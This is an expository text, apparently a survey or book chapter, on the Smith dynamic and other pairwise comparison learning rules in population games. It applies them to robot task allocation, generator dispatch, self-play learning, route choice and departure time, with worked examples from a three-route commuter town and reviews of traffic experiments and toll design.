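Drivers learn the travel time on their own road by driving it. For any other road, they have to try it, ask someone who uses it or rely on a published figure. Trying a road may mean a slow trip, and it shows only that day's travel time. Asking works only if somebody uses the road, so drivers who depend on reports lose much of the advantage that pairwise comparison has over imitation. Published figures can cover empty roads too, but the publisher needs a way to measure or calculate the time on them.

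Other payoffs are harder to observe. The owner of a machine can read the price of a rival manufacturer's part in a catalogue, but would have to buy many of the parts to find out how often they fail.

Errors in the figures undermine sign preservation. Suppose the town is at its equilibrium, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and each driver sees every difference in travel time with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five minutes. Routes 1 and 2 are equally fast, but half of the route 1 drivers who consider route 2 will think it faster. Averaged over the errors, the Smith rate between these two routes is about 2 instead of zero, and the rate to route 3, which is ten minutes slower, is about 0.04. On the commuters' scale, 2 per cent of drivers on each main road move to the other one every day for no benefit.

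The shares barely change, however. The flows between routes 1 and 2 cancel, and drivers who stray onto route 3 soon leave, so route 3 ends up with only about 0.2 per cent of the traffic.

An error that everyone shares does not cancel out. If all drivers get their travel times from an app that overstates route 1 by three minutes, traffic settles where the reported times are equal, with 40 per cent of drivers on route 1. Route 1 then actually takes 18 minutes and route 2 takes 21.

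### Estimates passed between neighbours

Some agents cannot observe any payoffs and must estimate them from what others tell them. *Learning Equilibrium with Estimated Payoffs in Population Games* (Park, 2024) analyses this problem for agents who divide a set of tasks among themselves. In one example, robots collect rubbish from several sites. The payoff for choosing a site is the amount of rubbish left there. Rubbish arrives at a constant rate, and robots remove it faster when there are more of them and when there is more to find. At equilibrium, all sites hold the same amount, and no other steady allocation of robots would make the largest pile smaller.

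A few leaders can see every pile. Each of the other robots sets its estimate to the average of its neighbours' latest estimates. Suppose a leader communicates with robot A, which also communicates with robot B. If a pile stays at 10 and both robots start with an estimate of zero, their errors halve every two rounds. But if the pile keeps growing by 1 per round, A's estimate eventually stays 3 too low and B's 4 too low.

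The estimates become accurate once the piles stop changing, but the piles may keep changing because robots act on inaccurate estimates. Park breaks this circle by slowing the alarm clocks, so that robots revise less often, the piles change more gradually, and the estimates can track them more closely. Park proves that a suitably decreasing revision rate leads the population to equilibrium, provided that the estimation errors stay bounded and disappear when the piles settle. Averaging meets both conditions if the communication network is fixed and connected. The proof also requires a delta-passive rule, such as the Smith rule.

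Slowing the clocks can leave robots at poor sites. If the rate falls as 1/(1 + t)², a clock rings only once on average over all time, so many robots would stop revising before they reached a good site. If it falls as 1/(1 + t), the clock never stops ringing, but one that starts at one ring a day rings only about 0.7 times on average between day 100 and day 200. Robots this slow would respond very late if rubbish began to arrive somewhere else. In Park's model all the clocks also run at the same rate, so the robots need a common schedule even though they choose their sites separately.

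### When the strategy sets the clock

With independent clocks, agents don't need to agree on who revises when, but a shared event can still make them revise together. An app that sends new travel times to every phone at half past seven could prompt much of the town to reconsider at once, and simultaneous revision can make the population overshoot. In Kara and Martins' example, machine owners choose a new part whenever the old one breaks. Independence here means that one owner's part does not fail because another's did. A defective batch would violate this assumption.

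The example also raises a subtler problem. Owners of unreliable parts have to choose more often, so each clock's rate depends on its owner's current strategy. Let λᵢ be the failure rate of manufacturer i's part. The payoff to buying from i is

pᵢ = −βλᵢ − Cᵢ

where β is the cost of a stoppage and Cᵢ is the price, which rises with demand. Kara and Martins propose a rate-modified protocol:

ρᵢⱼ = λᵢ φⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ) / τ

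The constant τ keeps the switching probabilities from adding up to more than one. The function φⱼ is impartial, as in the standard rule, and only the factor λᵢ depends on the current strategy. Owners don't need to calculate this factor, because the frequency of failures determines how often they revise their strategies.

The modified protocol is still a pairwise comparison rule. Its rest points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, and it converges in every potential game. For contractive games and payoff mechanisms with memory, the earlier proofs required impartiality. They relied on every switch lowering Rᵢ, which measures how much a user of strategy i can still gain by switching. Kara and Martins multiply Rᵢ by the revision rate λᵢ. A switch to a better strategy still lowers R, but it may raise the product if users of the better strategy revise much more often.

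The acceptable increase in frequency depends on how far R falls. Suppose an agent could gain 20 by switching to the best strategy and 5 by switching to a middling one. Under the Smith rule, R is ½(20² + 5²), or 212.5.

1. The agent moves to the best strategy at rate 20, after which R is zero.
2. The agent moves to the middling strategy at rate 5. It could then still gain 15, so R is ½ × 15², or 112.5.
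3. Weighted by these rates, the average value of R after a switch is (20 × 0 + 5 × 112.5)/25 = 22.5.

A switch therefore divides R by about 9.4 on average, so the product falls as long as no clock runs more than 9.4 times as fast as another. This example is nearly the worst case for three strategies, which fits the limit of just over 9 that Kara and Martins find numerically. With two strategies, there is no limit on the ratio of clock speeds, because an agent has nothing left to gain after switching. With more strategies, the limit is lower because agents can move to many middling ones.

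| Number of strategies | Ratio allowed for every rule with a single non-decreasing φ | Ratio allowed for the Smith rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 2 | above 9 |
| 10 | 1.125 | nearly 3 |

The middle column follows from the formula (n − 1)/(n − 2), where n is the number of strategies. It assumes that the same function φ applies to every candidate and never decreases as the payoff gain grows. If φ differs between candidates, there may be no tolerance. Kara and Martins give an example in which the switch rate to the best strategy is the square of the gain, while the rates to the other two equal the gain. When all the gains are tiny, their squares are far smaller, so agents nearly always move to a strategy barely better than their own, and R hardly falls.

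These ratios are sufficient for convergence but may be stricter than necessary. Kara and Martins tried and failed to construct a protocol that exceeded the limit and was not delta-passive.

A market for memory chips, with invented figures, illustrates the theorem. Chips from three manufacturers fail at rates of 5, 4 and 3 for industrial users and 10, 9 and 5 for automotive users, so within each group the fastest clock runs at most twice as fast as the slowest. Two thirds of each group start with the first manufacturer, the least reliable. Under the modified Smith rule, all industrial users end up with the second manufacturer and all automotive users with the third, the most reliable. Industrial users then bear a total cost of 10.2, including stoppages, compared with 11 if they used the first manufacturer and 11.5 if they used the third, where demand from automotive users has raised the price.

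### Trips that take several stages

An exponential clock implies that a driver who set out forty minutes ago is no more likely to arrive in the next minute than one who has just left home. The Erlang model of Kara and colleagues is more realistic because an agent has to finish m tasks in a row before revising. The standard deviation of the time between revisions is the mean divided by √m, or half the mean with four tasks.

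The shares of the strategies are then no longer enough to predict what happens next. If everyone on route 1 has just set out, nobody there can revise soon, whereas if they are all about to arrive, they can all revise soon. Kara and colleagues therefore track the share xᵢ,ₗ of agents who are at task l of strategy i:

dxᵢ,₁/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ,ₘ ρⱼᵢ − λxᵢ,₁

dxᵢ,ₗ/dt = λ(xᵢ,ₗ₋₁ − xᵢ,ₗ) for every later task l

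Here λ is the rate at which agents complete each task, and the sum includes agents who finish strategy i and start it again. Only agents at the last task can switch strategies. At equilibrium, the totals for the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the users of each strategy are spread evenly over its tasks.

Every pairwise comparison rule still converges in potential games because the potential can stop rising permanently only at an equilibrium. Its rate of increase is calculated as before, except that only agents at the last task contribute. The potential can therefore pause when all the agents with something to gain are at earlier tasks, but it rises again once they reach the last task.

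Bunching is a greater concern in contractive games. Agents who start a strategy together will later revise at similar times, so the convergence proof works only if agents complete tasks fast enough for the users of each strategy to spread out over them. The required speed depends on the number of strategies, the highest possible switch rate and how strongly payoffs respond to the state. Agents don't need to know the game to follow the rule, but they can't work out this speed from current payoffs, so someone who knows the game has to check that the theorem applies.

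### Comparing only neighbouring strategies

Agents may be able to compare their strategy with only a few others. A robot can move only to an adjacent site, for example, and a controller may receive data from only some of the machines in a network. We can represent this by a graph whose nodes are strategies and whose links show which pairs agents can compare. If Nᵢ is the set of strategies linked to i, the distributed Smith dynamic is

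dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ∈Nᵢ xⱼ[pᵢ − pⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ∈Nᵢ [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊

The only change from the Smith dynamic is that both sums run over neighbours. Agents still switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, so positive correlation holds and the population comes to rest in every potential game, but Nash stationarity may fail.

Suppose drivers can compare route 3 with each of the other two routes but cannot compare routes 1 and 2 with each other. If everyone is on route 1, the trip takes 30 minutes. They can compare it only with route 3, which also takes 30 minutes, so they all stay, even though the empty route 2 would take 15. Every split between routes 1 and 2 is a rest point, because route 3 is never faster than either of them.

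Mandal and Tallapragada (2020), in *Dynamics of a Stratified Population of Optimum Seeking Agents on a Network*, give a similar example with three nodes in a chain, where the middle one is very unattractive. Every split between the two ends is a restricted equilibrium, meaning that no agent has a better neighbouring strategy. Linking the ends leaves only the even split as an equilibrium. They prove that the population always approaches the set of restricted equilibria if the payoff to each strategy falls as its own share grows, agents move only to better neighbours, and the population keeps moving as long as some agent has a better neighbour. The distributed Smith dynamic meets these conditions in the three-route town.

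In the second part of the work, Mandal and Tallapragada give a condition under which the restricted equilibrium is unique despite missing links. They rank strategies by the payoff each would have if nobody used it. The condition is that every two strategies are connected by a path on which no strategy ranks below both an earlier one and a later one.

Routes 1, 2 and 3 take 10, 15 and 30 minutes when empty. A chain in the order 1, 3, 2 has a valley at route 3. A chain in the order 1, 2, 3 has no valley, so the town would reach (0.5, 0.5, 0) from every starting state even though drivers could not compare routes 1 and 3.

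Mandal and Tallapragada developed these results for a stratified population, in which agents at the same node receive different payoffs and newcomers receive the lowest. Suppose 80 per cent of the population is at a node where payoffs decline evenly from 0 for the earliest arrivals to −0.8 for the latest, and a neighbouring empty node offers −0.5. If everyone at the first node received −0.8, the Smith rule would move agents at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. In the stratified version, the rate is only 0.045, because only the most recent arrivals would gain by leaving and most would gain little.

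Mandal and Tallapragada compare this selfish behaviour with two kinds of coordination. In one, all the agents at a node plan their moves jointly. In the other, a central planner directs the whole population to maximise its total payoff, looking one move ahead. If there are no valleys, all three processes lead to the same state, which also has the highest total payoff. If there are valleys, all three can get stuck, possibly in different states. Mandal and Tallapragada use the starting state and the graph to calculate upper and lower bounds on the final total payoff.

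This efficiency result depends on stratification. In the commuters' town, where everyone on a road has the same travel time, equilibrium does not minimise average travel time.

### Dispatching generators

*Online Network-Constrained Dispatch of Distributed Generators in Radial Networks* (Abdelghany, Ocampo-Martinez and Quijano, 2020) uses the Smith dynamic to divide electricity production among small generators. The population is the total demand, and each generator is a strategy whose share is the fraction of demand it supplies. Controllers run the mean dynamic directly as an algorithm, so no agent needs an alarm clock to time its revisions.

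A generator's payoff is a large constant minus its marginal cost, the cost of producing slightly more. If two generators within their limits had different marginal costs, shifting some production to the cheaper one would save money. Total cost is therefore lowest when payoffs are equal. Large penalties keep generators within their limits, and total output always matches demand because the dynamic only moves supply from one generator to another.

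Earlier work used the replicator dynamic, under which a generator whose initial share is zero stays idle. One method began by assigning each load to its nearest generator, so it could leave an efficient generator permanently idle. When information passes only between neighbours, no demand can move through an idle generator, which cuts the graph. Under the Smith rule, an idle generator starts up as soon as its payoff exceeds that of a neighbour in use.

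Abdelghany and colleagues simulate a day in a 110-node local grid with six power sources. The Smith dynamic converges to the same outputs as a standard central optimiser. At the peak demand of 57 kilowatts, the listed costs and limits imply that the five cheaper generators run at full capacity and the transformer supplies the last 2 kilowatts.

When a power line is overloaded, controllers at its ends broadcast a penalty to the generators that add to the overload and a bonus to those that relieve it. In a test with one line limited to 28 kilowatts, the controllers detect an overload after 53 iterations, the penalised generator reduces its output, and the system settles by iteration 201.

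The simulations allow every generator to exchange information with every other, so they do not test limited comparison. Abdelghany and colleagues suggest that, apart from the extinction problem, distributed dynamics can match the results of centralised ones. However, a valley, where a costlier generator separates two cheaper ones, can also prevent this. Suppose a generator with a marginal cost of about 2 supplies a demand of 8 kilowatts and can exchange information only with a generator whose marginal cost is 5, which is linked to a third whose marginal cost is 1. No supply would shift to the expensive generator, so none would reach the cheapest.

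### Learning from one's own rewards

A learning algorithm can run the Smith rule without broadcasts or reports from neighbours if it estimates payoffs from its own experience. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, design one for two players who play the same game repeatedly. The shares in the Smith formula become the probabilities with which one player chooses its actions. In each round, a player does the following:

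1. It picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and receives a reward.
2. It stores the action and the reward in a memory that holds the last K rounds.
3. It calculates the average stored reward for each action.
4. It moves a little probability from each action to those with higher averages, in proportion to the difference. The learning rate α sets the size of the step.

The memory is necessary because the Smith rule responds only to gains. Suppose two actions are equally good and each yields 1 or −1 with equal probability. If a player compared single rewards, the other action would appear better by 2 a quarter of the time, so the average apparent gain from switching would be 0.5. With 500 rewards stored for each action, that gain falls to about 0.025. The replicator dynamic, by contrast, is linear in payoffs, so a learning algorithm can reproduce it on average from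 one reward at a time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm follows the Smith dynamic ever more closely as the memory grows, provided that αK also shrinks to zero. This condition ensures that the stored rewards reflect the players' current behaviour. In two of their experiments K is 1,000 and α is 0.00001, so αK is 0.01.

These two experiments use matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double when rock meets paper. In both games, the probabilities closely follow the Smith dynamic towards equilibrium, with some random variation.

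In a harder test, a single agent plays rock-paper-scissors against itself while the payoffs change. One of the three match-ups counts up to six times as much as the others, and both its weight and which match-up it is change gradually. The equilibrium moves with the weights. When rock against paper has the sixfold weight, the equilibrium is to play scissors three quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare their algorithm with Cross learning, which follows the replicator dynamic when its steps are small.

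Both methods approach equilibrium before the game starts to change. Cross learning then drifts away, and after 2.1 million steps its distance from equilibrium is more than a third of the possible maximum. The replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium in this game, and as the equilibrium moves, the circle widens until the agent almost stops trying some actions. The Smith version stays close to the moving equilibrium. A version that compares actions with the average reward (BNN) approaches it more slowly but seems to end up slightly closer.

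The algorithm assigns an average reward of zero to any action that does not appear in memory. This is a reasonable guess in a zero-sum game but could cause trouble in other games. If all rewards are positive, a missing action looks worse than every action in memory and may never be played again, so the algorithm loses the Smith rule's ability to revive unused strategies. If all rewards are negative, as with travel times, a missing action looks better than every action in memory, and the player will try it again.

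### What stays with the designer

In the engineering examples, a designer has to choose payoffs whose equilibrium is worth reaching. Park makes the payoff equal to the remaining work so that no site falls behind, and Abdelghany and colleagues use marginal costs so that the equilibrium has a low cost. Kara and Martins note that the Nash equilibria of a game with a concave potential are exactly the states that maximise the potential, so a designer who can make the potential match the goal can leave the agents to reach it on their own.

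Setting an efficient toll takes knowledge that the drivers themselves don't need. In the commuters' town, the average trip is shortest when about 42 per cent of drivers take route 1 and the rest take route 2. A toll on route 1 equivalent to 2.5 minutes of travel time would make this split an equilibrium, and drivers would reach it by themselves. But to calculate that toll, the town would have to know how quickly each road slows down as it fills.

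Publishing information can matter as much as changing payoffs. When the town's drivers cannot compare routes 1 and 2, they can all stay on route 1, where the trip takes 30 minutes. If the town published the travel time on route 2, drivers would start to switch, and everyone's trip would eventually take 20 minutes.

A false figure can have the same effect as a toll. If drivers took all their travel times from an app that overstated route 1 by 2.5 minutes, they would settle with 42 per cent of them on route 1, without paying anything. The effect would be weaker if drivers timed their own trips. Those on route 1 would know how long it took and would leave only if more than half of the town used it. Those on route 2 would see the inflated figure for route 1 and switch to it only if its share was below 42 per cent. With nobody on route 3, any split between these limits would be a rest point.

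## Route choice and traffic assignment

Before a city widens a motorway or lowers the toll on a bridge, its planners want to know how traffic will respond. In *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) explain that such forecasts are hard because people are inconsistent and because most infrastructure lasts for decades, so the forecasts have to reach far ahead. A central step is the traffic assignment problem, which is to predict how many vehicles will use each road, given the road network and the number of trips between each pair of places.

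The three-route town is a small example of this problem. A real network has many links, or stretches of road, each with a function that gives the travel time for any amount of traffic. Routes can share links, so the traffic on a link is the sum of the flows on all the routes that use it.

In 1952 J. G. Wardrop proposed the equilibrium condition that no driver could save time by taking another route between the same two places. A Wardrop equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium of a population game with one population for each pair of places.

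### Smith's model

Wardrop's condition describes where traffic should end up but not how it gets there. Smith added the missing process in 1984. His drivers swap from route r to a cheaper route s between the same two places at the rate

X_r [C_r − C_s]₊

where X_r is the flow on route r and C_r is its cost, which can include tolls as well as time. Divided by the flow, this is the switch rate of the Smith rule.

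Mounce explains in *Existence, uniqueness and stability of equilibrium in dynamic traffic networks* that the formula follows naturally from the equilibrium condition, because it turns each violation of that condition into a flow of drivers to the lower-cost route.

His theorem makes two assumptions: costs are monotone functions of flows, and there are no explicit capacity restrictions. Every solution then converges to the set of Wardrop equilibria. Monotone means that for any two flow patterns X and Y

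Σᵣ (C_r(X) − C_r(Y))(X_r − Y_r) ≥ 0

which is the condition for a contractive game, written with costs in place of payoffs. The later theorem on impartial rules therefore contains Smith's result as a special case. His Lyapunov function, the sum of X_r[C_r − C_s]₊² over all pairs of routes, is twice the function Ψ from that theorem.

Checking monotonicity route by route would be hopeless in a city, but it is easy link by link. Suppose link costs are separable, meaning that the time on each link depends only on that link's own traffic. A route's cost is the sum of its link costs, so the sum above can be regrouped by links:

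Σₗ (cₗ(xₗ) − cₗ(yₗ))(xₗ − yₗ)

Here xₗ and yₗ are the traffic on link l in the two patterns. If more traffic never makes a link faster, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. The argument works for any network, however many links its routes share.

Monotonicity does not require separable travel times, but it fails if traffic on each route delays drivers on the other route more than its own drivers. Suppose two routes cross, and their travel times in minutes are 10 + 5x₁ + 15x₂ and 10 + 5x₂ + 15x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of drivers on each route. If everyone is on route 1, it takes 15 minutes and route 2 would take 25. The reverse holds if everyone is on route 2, so both states are equilibria. The even split is also an equilibrium, but any small imbalance grows.

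The capacity assumption rules out hard limits, such as a law that at most 40 per cent of drivers may use route 1. Under such a limit, drivers on other routes might want to swap to a full road but be unable to, so both the swapping rule and the definition of equilibrium would need changing. Roads that only become very slow when crowded do not require these changes.

### Why the rule suits drivers

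Traffic nearly meets the conditions that make pairwise comparison attractive, because there are many drivers, they can often find recent travel times, and they have no shared plan. Letting drivers switch to unused routes also matters more here than in most applications. Planners often use assignment models to predict the effects of a new road, which has no traffic when it opens. In a model of pure imitation, drivers only copy routes that others already use, so the new road would stay empty.

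### More routes than anyone can consider

A driver crossing a street grid of ten blocks by ten from corner to corner, without detours, has 184,756 routes to choose from. If only one of them were faster than the current route, and the driver considered one at random each day, finding it would take about 500 years on average. Modellers therefore have to give drivers a short list of sensible routes, and the list affects the result. If it contains two versions of a route that differ by a single side street, drivers consider that route twice as often, so traffic initially moves there about twice as fast. The equilibrium traffic on each road does not change, provided the list still contains every route that drivers would use at equilibrium.

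The flow on each route can also remain undetermined even when the traffic on every road is known. Suppose drivers first choose between two identical roads, A and B, and then between two more, C and D. In equilibrium, each road carries half the traffic. This happens if a quarter of the drivers use each of the four routes, but also if half use A and C while the other half use B and D. All routes take equally long in both cases, so both patterns are rest points of Smith's dynamic. The starting state determines which one the drivers reach.

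This is why Smith's theorem guarantees convergence to a set of equilibria. Mounce notes that the traffic on each link is still unique if every link slows down as its traffic grows. These link totals are enough to forecast congestion, but a planner cannot use them to work out how many drivers would be disrupted by closing A and C together, because that would be three quarters of drivers in the first pattern and half in the second.

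### Drivers who misjudge travel times

Drivers also misjudge travel times. Transport researchers allow for this with the stochastic user equilibrium, in which the share of drivers on each route equals the probability that a driver perceives that route as the fastest. If the errors follow the distribution from which the logit rule is derived, the rule gives these probabilities.

With the noise parameter η equal to five minutes, the shares of drivers on the three routes in the town would settle at about (0.478, 0.467, 0.056). The routes would take 19.6, 19.7 and 30.3 minutes respectively, and the average trip would last 20.2 minutes, slightly longer than at the Wardrop equilibrium. No driver would see a reason to switch, although some would if they knew the true times.

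Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, adapt the 1984 model to drivers who perceive travel costs with random errors. They show that these errors shift the rest points to stochastic user equilibria. For logit choice, they also construct a Lyapunov function and prove convergence when costs are monotone, continuously differentiable and bounded. The bound excludes formulas in which travel time grows without limit as a road approaches its capacity.

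### Queues

All these results treat the flow on a road as a single number. During rush hour the flow changes by the minute, and drivers who set out late wait behind those who set out early. Mounce studies a model in which a queue forms at the end of a link whenever traffic exceeds the exit's capacity. The state is a curve for each route, showing how many drivers enter it at each moment of the day. Drivers who leave at 8:10 on a route that proves slow may switch to another route at the same time the next day, at a rate given by Smith's formula.

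Convergence still follows if costs are monotone, and the Lyapunov function is the sum of Smith's function over all departure times. Costs are monotone if each route has at most one congested bottleneck and no bottleneck's capacity falls during the day. Monotonicity generally fails when a route has several congested bottlenecks. A queue at the first holds back traffic that would otherwise have reached the second, so extra drivers can increase delays for some people and reduce them for others. Mounce refers to a simple network in which Smith's function is no longer a Lyapunov function.

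That alone does not prove that drivers fail to settle, since another function might work. But Mounce warns that networks with several origins and destinations may have separate equilibria, each attracting traffic from different starting patterns. A city's traffic could then stay at a poor equilibrium even though a better one exists, unless a policy steered it to the better one.

Decay-monotonicity, a weaker property, also guarantees convergence. It discounts effects at different times of day by an exponential factor and allows capacity to vary. However, it has only been shown to hold when each route has at most one bottleneck and the travel time to that bottleneck is constant, which Mounce considers unlikely in practice.

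### Choosing when to leave

Drivers can also change their departure time, and the theory has serious problems with this choice. The standard model, which William Vickrey published in 1969, has a single bottleneck and no choice of route. Each driver's cost is the time spent queueing plus a penalty for arriving early or late.

A calculation shows why the convergence theorems don't apply here. Suppose the bottleneck passes ten cars a minute and has a queue throughout the rush hour. Everyone who leaves in the first half arrives early, and the rest arrive late. A minute of earliness is as bad as half a minute of queueing, and a minute of lateness is as bad as two minutes of queueing. Now 20 drivers move from the first half to the second, with departures spread evenly within each half.

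- The average wait falls by one minute in both halves, because the queue builds up later.
- A driver in the first half saves that minute but arrives a minute earlier, for a net gain of 0.5.
- A driver in the second half saves the minute and is also a minute less late, for a gain of 3.

The second half has become more attractive relative to the first because more drivers chose it. In a contractive game the opposite would happen.

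Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, investigate whether differences between drivers could restore stability. In Vickrey's original model, all drivers are alike, and in equilibrium each is indifferent between all the departure times in use. Bar-Gera and colleagues let the penalties for arriving early or late vary continuously across drivers, so that those who mind earliness least also mind lateness most. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the drivers who mind earliness least arrive first. Each driver then has a single best arrival time, so one would expect this equilibrium to be more stable.

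They prove that it is unstable under a class of processes they call ordered local pressure-related. In these processes, drivers keep their order of departure from day to day, and each responds only to the local slope of their own cost. A driver leaves earlier if arriving slightly earlier would have reduced that cost, and later if arriving slightly later would have reduced it.

1. Take a day on which waits differ from their equilibrium values, and find the first arrival time at which the difference is largest. Suppose that the wait there is too long.
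2. Just before that time, the excess wait is still growing. Drivers who arrive then would have done better to arrive slightly earlier, so the next day they set out earlier.
3. Their neighbours do the same, and the order stays as it was. The bottleneck still releases cars at the same rate, so they all arrive exactly when they did before, after a longer wait.
4. The largest difference therefore cannot shrink, however small it was at the start.

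If the wait is too short, the same reasoning applies in reverse. The theorem shows that waits never return to equilibrium, but not that the deviation grows, although the paper's conclusion describes travellers moving further away.

Smith's rule falls outside this class because it lets drivers compare their departure time with all others and doesn't preserve their order. Bar-Gera and colleagues expect such rules to be even less stable, but leave that question open for their own model. They report that Guo, Yang and Huang proved in 2018 that the continuous-time version of Smith's rule and several other dynamics are unstable in Vickrey's original model. Takamasa Iryo proved the same for the replicator dynamic in 2019.

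In 2021, Wen-Long Jin proposed a process in which drivers respond only to neighbouring time slots, and it converged in his simulations with identical drivers. Simulations of a logit rule have also converged, but only when drivers care little about queues and punctuality compared with other, unobserved factors.

Bar-Gera and colleagues cite several field studies that found traffic patterns relatively stable from day to day after allowing for weekday, season and incidents. The models must therefore be wrong about either how drivers adjust or how the bottleneck works. Leaving out differences in drivers' penalties does not seem to explain the error.

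### What drivers do in experiments

Theorists have mostly chosen the adjustment rate for convenience. Many studies assume a plausible constant, as *Surrogate Based Simulation Optimization* notes, and don't calibrate it against observed traffic.

Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018), in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, tested Smith's formula directly. They recruited 268 people, mostly students at a Chinese university, who chose one of three routes by phone each day for 26 days. Each morning they saw the previous day's travel times. Those who picked the fastest route won a random prize averaging one yuan. All three routes took 30 minutes when empty and 142 minutes at equilibrium, where each carried a third of the participants.

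Traffic fluctuated widely at first and less over time. Ye and colleagues ended the experiment because traffic was close to equilibrium on day 26. The final state is therefore weak evidence that traffic had settled, although the shrinking fluctuations suggest that it had.

Ye and colleagues then fitted five models, each with one adjustable rate. Three correspond to rules from evolutionary game theory: Smith's rule, pairwise proportional imitation and comparison with the average. In every model, predicted net movement between routes was positively related to the movement observed the next day. For Smith's rule, the fitted rate was 0.000635 per minute, so a route would lose about 6 per cent of its drivers in a day to one that was 100 minutes faster. This estimate is uncertain because the size of the errors varied with the predicted movement. When the researchers reweighted the data to correct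 for this, the 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero. A version of the rule that divides the cost difference by the average travel time avoided the problem and gave a clear fit.

None of the five models reproduced the fluctuations over the whole period. At the fitted rate, Smith's rule would remove between half and three quarters of a small imbalance each day, so simulated route choices would settle within about a week. The participants' choices did not settle that quickly, perhaps partly because there were so few participants. Near equilibrium, one extra driver added about four minutes to a route, so the assumption that each agent is negligible did not hold. If 268 people chose at random, the number on each route would typically vary by about eight, enough to change its travel time by half an hour.

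In more flexible versions of the models, switching appeared to rise less than proportionally with the time saved. This contradicts Smith's exact formula but not pairwise comparison, which allows any function that increases in this way. The prize may explain the pattern, since it rewarded being on the fastest route regardless of how many minutes a participant saved. A second departure is harder to accommodate. The model makes the outflow from a route proportional to its traffic, but in the flexible version of Smith's rule, busier routes lost fewer drivers for a given time difference.

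The experiment could not separate Smith's rule from imitation. The two rules' best simulated paths almost overlapped, as expected, because the rules differ only by a factor equal to the share already using the candidate route, and all the shares are equal at this equilibrium. Participants were told travel times but not what others had chosen, so they had little opportunity to imitate, yet the imitation formula predicted their movements about as well as Smith's did. An experiment with a fast but nearly empty route would distinguish the two rules much better.

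Route-switching behaviour also depends on the network. In *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice*, Wang, Guo and Huang (2021) report a laboratory study of four networks. Participants tended to leave a route after a long trip, as Smith's rule predicts, but equilibrium was hard to sustain. When there were more routes, participants switched more often and equilibrium was harder to reach. The fitted adjustment rates differed significantly between networks, so a rate measured in one network may not apply to another.

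Some people do the opposite of what the rule prescribes. *Contrarians do better* (Meneguzzer, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants who responded contrary to the information they received did better than the rest. Such behaviour can help when everyone revises at once and traffic overshoots, but it violates sign preservation.

*Day-to-day route choice modeling incorporating inertial behavior* draws on a real-world experiment to describe drivers who keep to their route even when it is no longer the shortest. Pairwise comparison can represent this inertia with low switch rates, but habit, satisfaction with a good enough route, or misperception could also explain it. Observed choices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

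### Learning rates from real trips

Fitting a single rate also leaves open how far the estimate could be off by chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, address this with a Bayesian method that estimates drivers' behaviour together with its uncertainty. They do not fit Smith's rule. Their model follows Joel Horowitz, who in 1984 proposed drivers who remember past travel times:

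V(new) = (1 − η)V(old) + ηC

V is the perceived cost of a route and C is its latest actual cost. The learning rate η (not the noise parameter from the logit rule) is the weight on the most recent day. Drivers then choose by the logit rule, so they sometimes take a route they believe is slower.

Wu and colleagues use Smith's model only to simulate data. They generated route choices from a version in which drivers also have a small probability of moving to a higher-cost route, then fitted Horowitz's model to those choices. The predictions were worse than when the fitted model had generated the data, but they improved considerably with more days of data. Wu and colleagues conclude that different kinds of adjustment can produce similar traffic, so a good fit does not prove that drivers behave as the model assumes. The same caution applies to the 26-day experiment.

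They also applied the method to laboratory data. In one experiment, a link had a cost of 20 on a fifth of occasions and 1 on the rest. When participants had to commit to a route at the start, the model accounted for most of the day-to-day variation. It fitted much worse when they learned the link's cost on the way and could change route. Drivers in Smith's model also keep to one route for the whole trip, so his model would probably also fit poorly when drivers follow live navigation.

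The field data come from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where Wu and colleagues tracked vehicles during the evening rush hour on 66 weekdays in spring 2022. They selected three pairs of places linked by clearly different routes. For one pair, the motorway took 11.0 minutes on average and the local roads took 11.9, and the data contain about two motorway trips and one local trip per day.

The estimated learning rate was 0.024. At that rate, a driver's earlier impressions lose half their weight in about 28 weekdays, or nearly six weeks. Wu and colleagues treated any rate below about 0.01 as practically zero and found an 83 per cent probability that the true rate was higher, which is moderate evidence that these commuters were learning at all.

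Travel times also explain only part of drivers' choices. With the estimated sensitivity, a driver who perceived exactly the average difference of 0.9 minutes would have about a 58 per cent probability of taking the motorway, but the observed share was 69 per cent. In the estimated model, this gap is largely due to a preference that drivers already had when the observations began. Commuters also made no trip on more than 60 per cent of weekdays, whereas Smith's model keeps the number of trips fixed.

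Overall, the data support the direction of Smith's rule, since traffic on average moves from slower to faster routes, but not his exact formula. They also have not shown that individual drivers compare routes in pairs.

### Tolls that lead drivers to the best pattern

Even if every driver followed the rule perfectly, the average trip in the three-route town would settle at 20 minutes instead of the 19.8 possible at (0.417, 0.583, 0), because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. An extra driver on route 1 slows everyone already there, adding a total delay proportional to 20x₁. On route 2, the added delay is proportional to 10x₂.

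Economists' standard remedy is a marginal-cost toll, which charges drivers for exactly this delay. Measured in minutes, the tolls are 20x₁, 10x₂ and 5x₃. Drivers then compare routes by time and toll together:

- route 1: 10 + 40x₁
- route 2: 15 + 20x₂
- route 3: 30 + 10x₃

At the best split, the tolls on routes 1 and 2 are about 8.3 and 5.8 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then 26.7 minutes on each route, less than the 30 minutes on the empty route 3, so nobody has a reason to switch.

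The new costs are the derivatives of the average travel time, 10x₁ + 20x₁² + 15x₂ + 10x₂² + 30x₃ + 5x₃², so the potential of the tolled game is minus the average travel time. Every profitable switch therefore now shortens the average trip. If the town introduces the tolls at the old equilibrium, route 1 costs 30 and route 2 costs 25. Drivers following the Smith rule at the commuters' rate then move halfway to the best split in about two and a half days.

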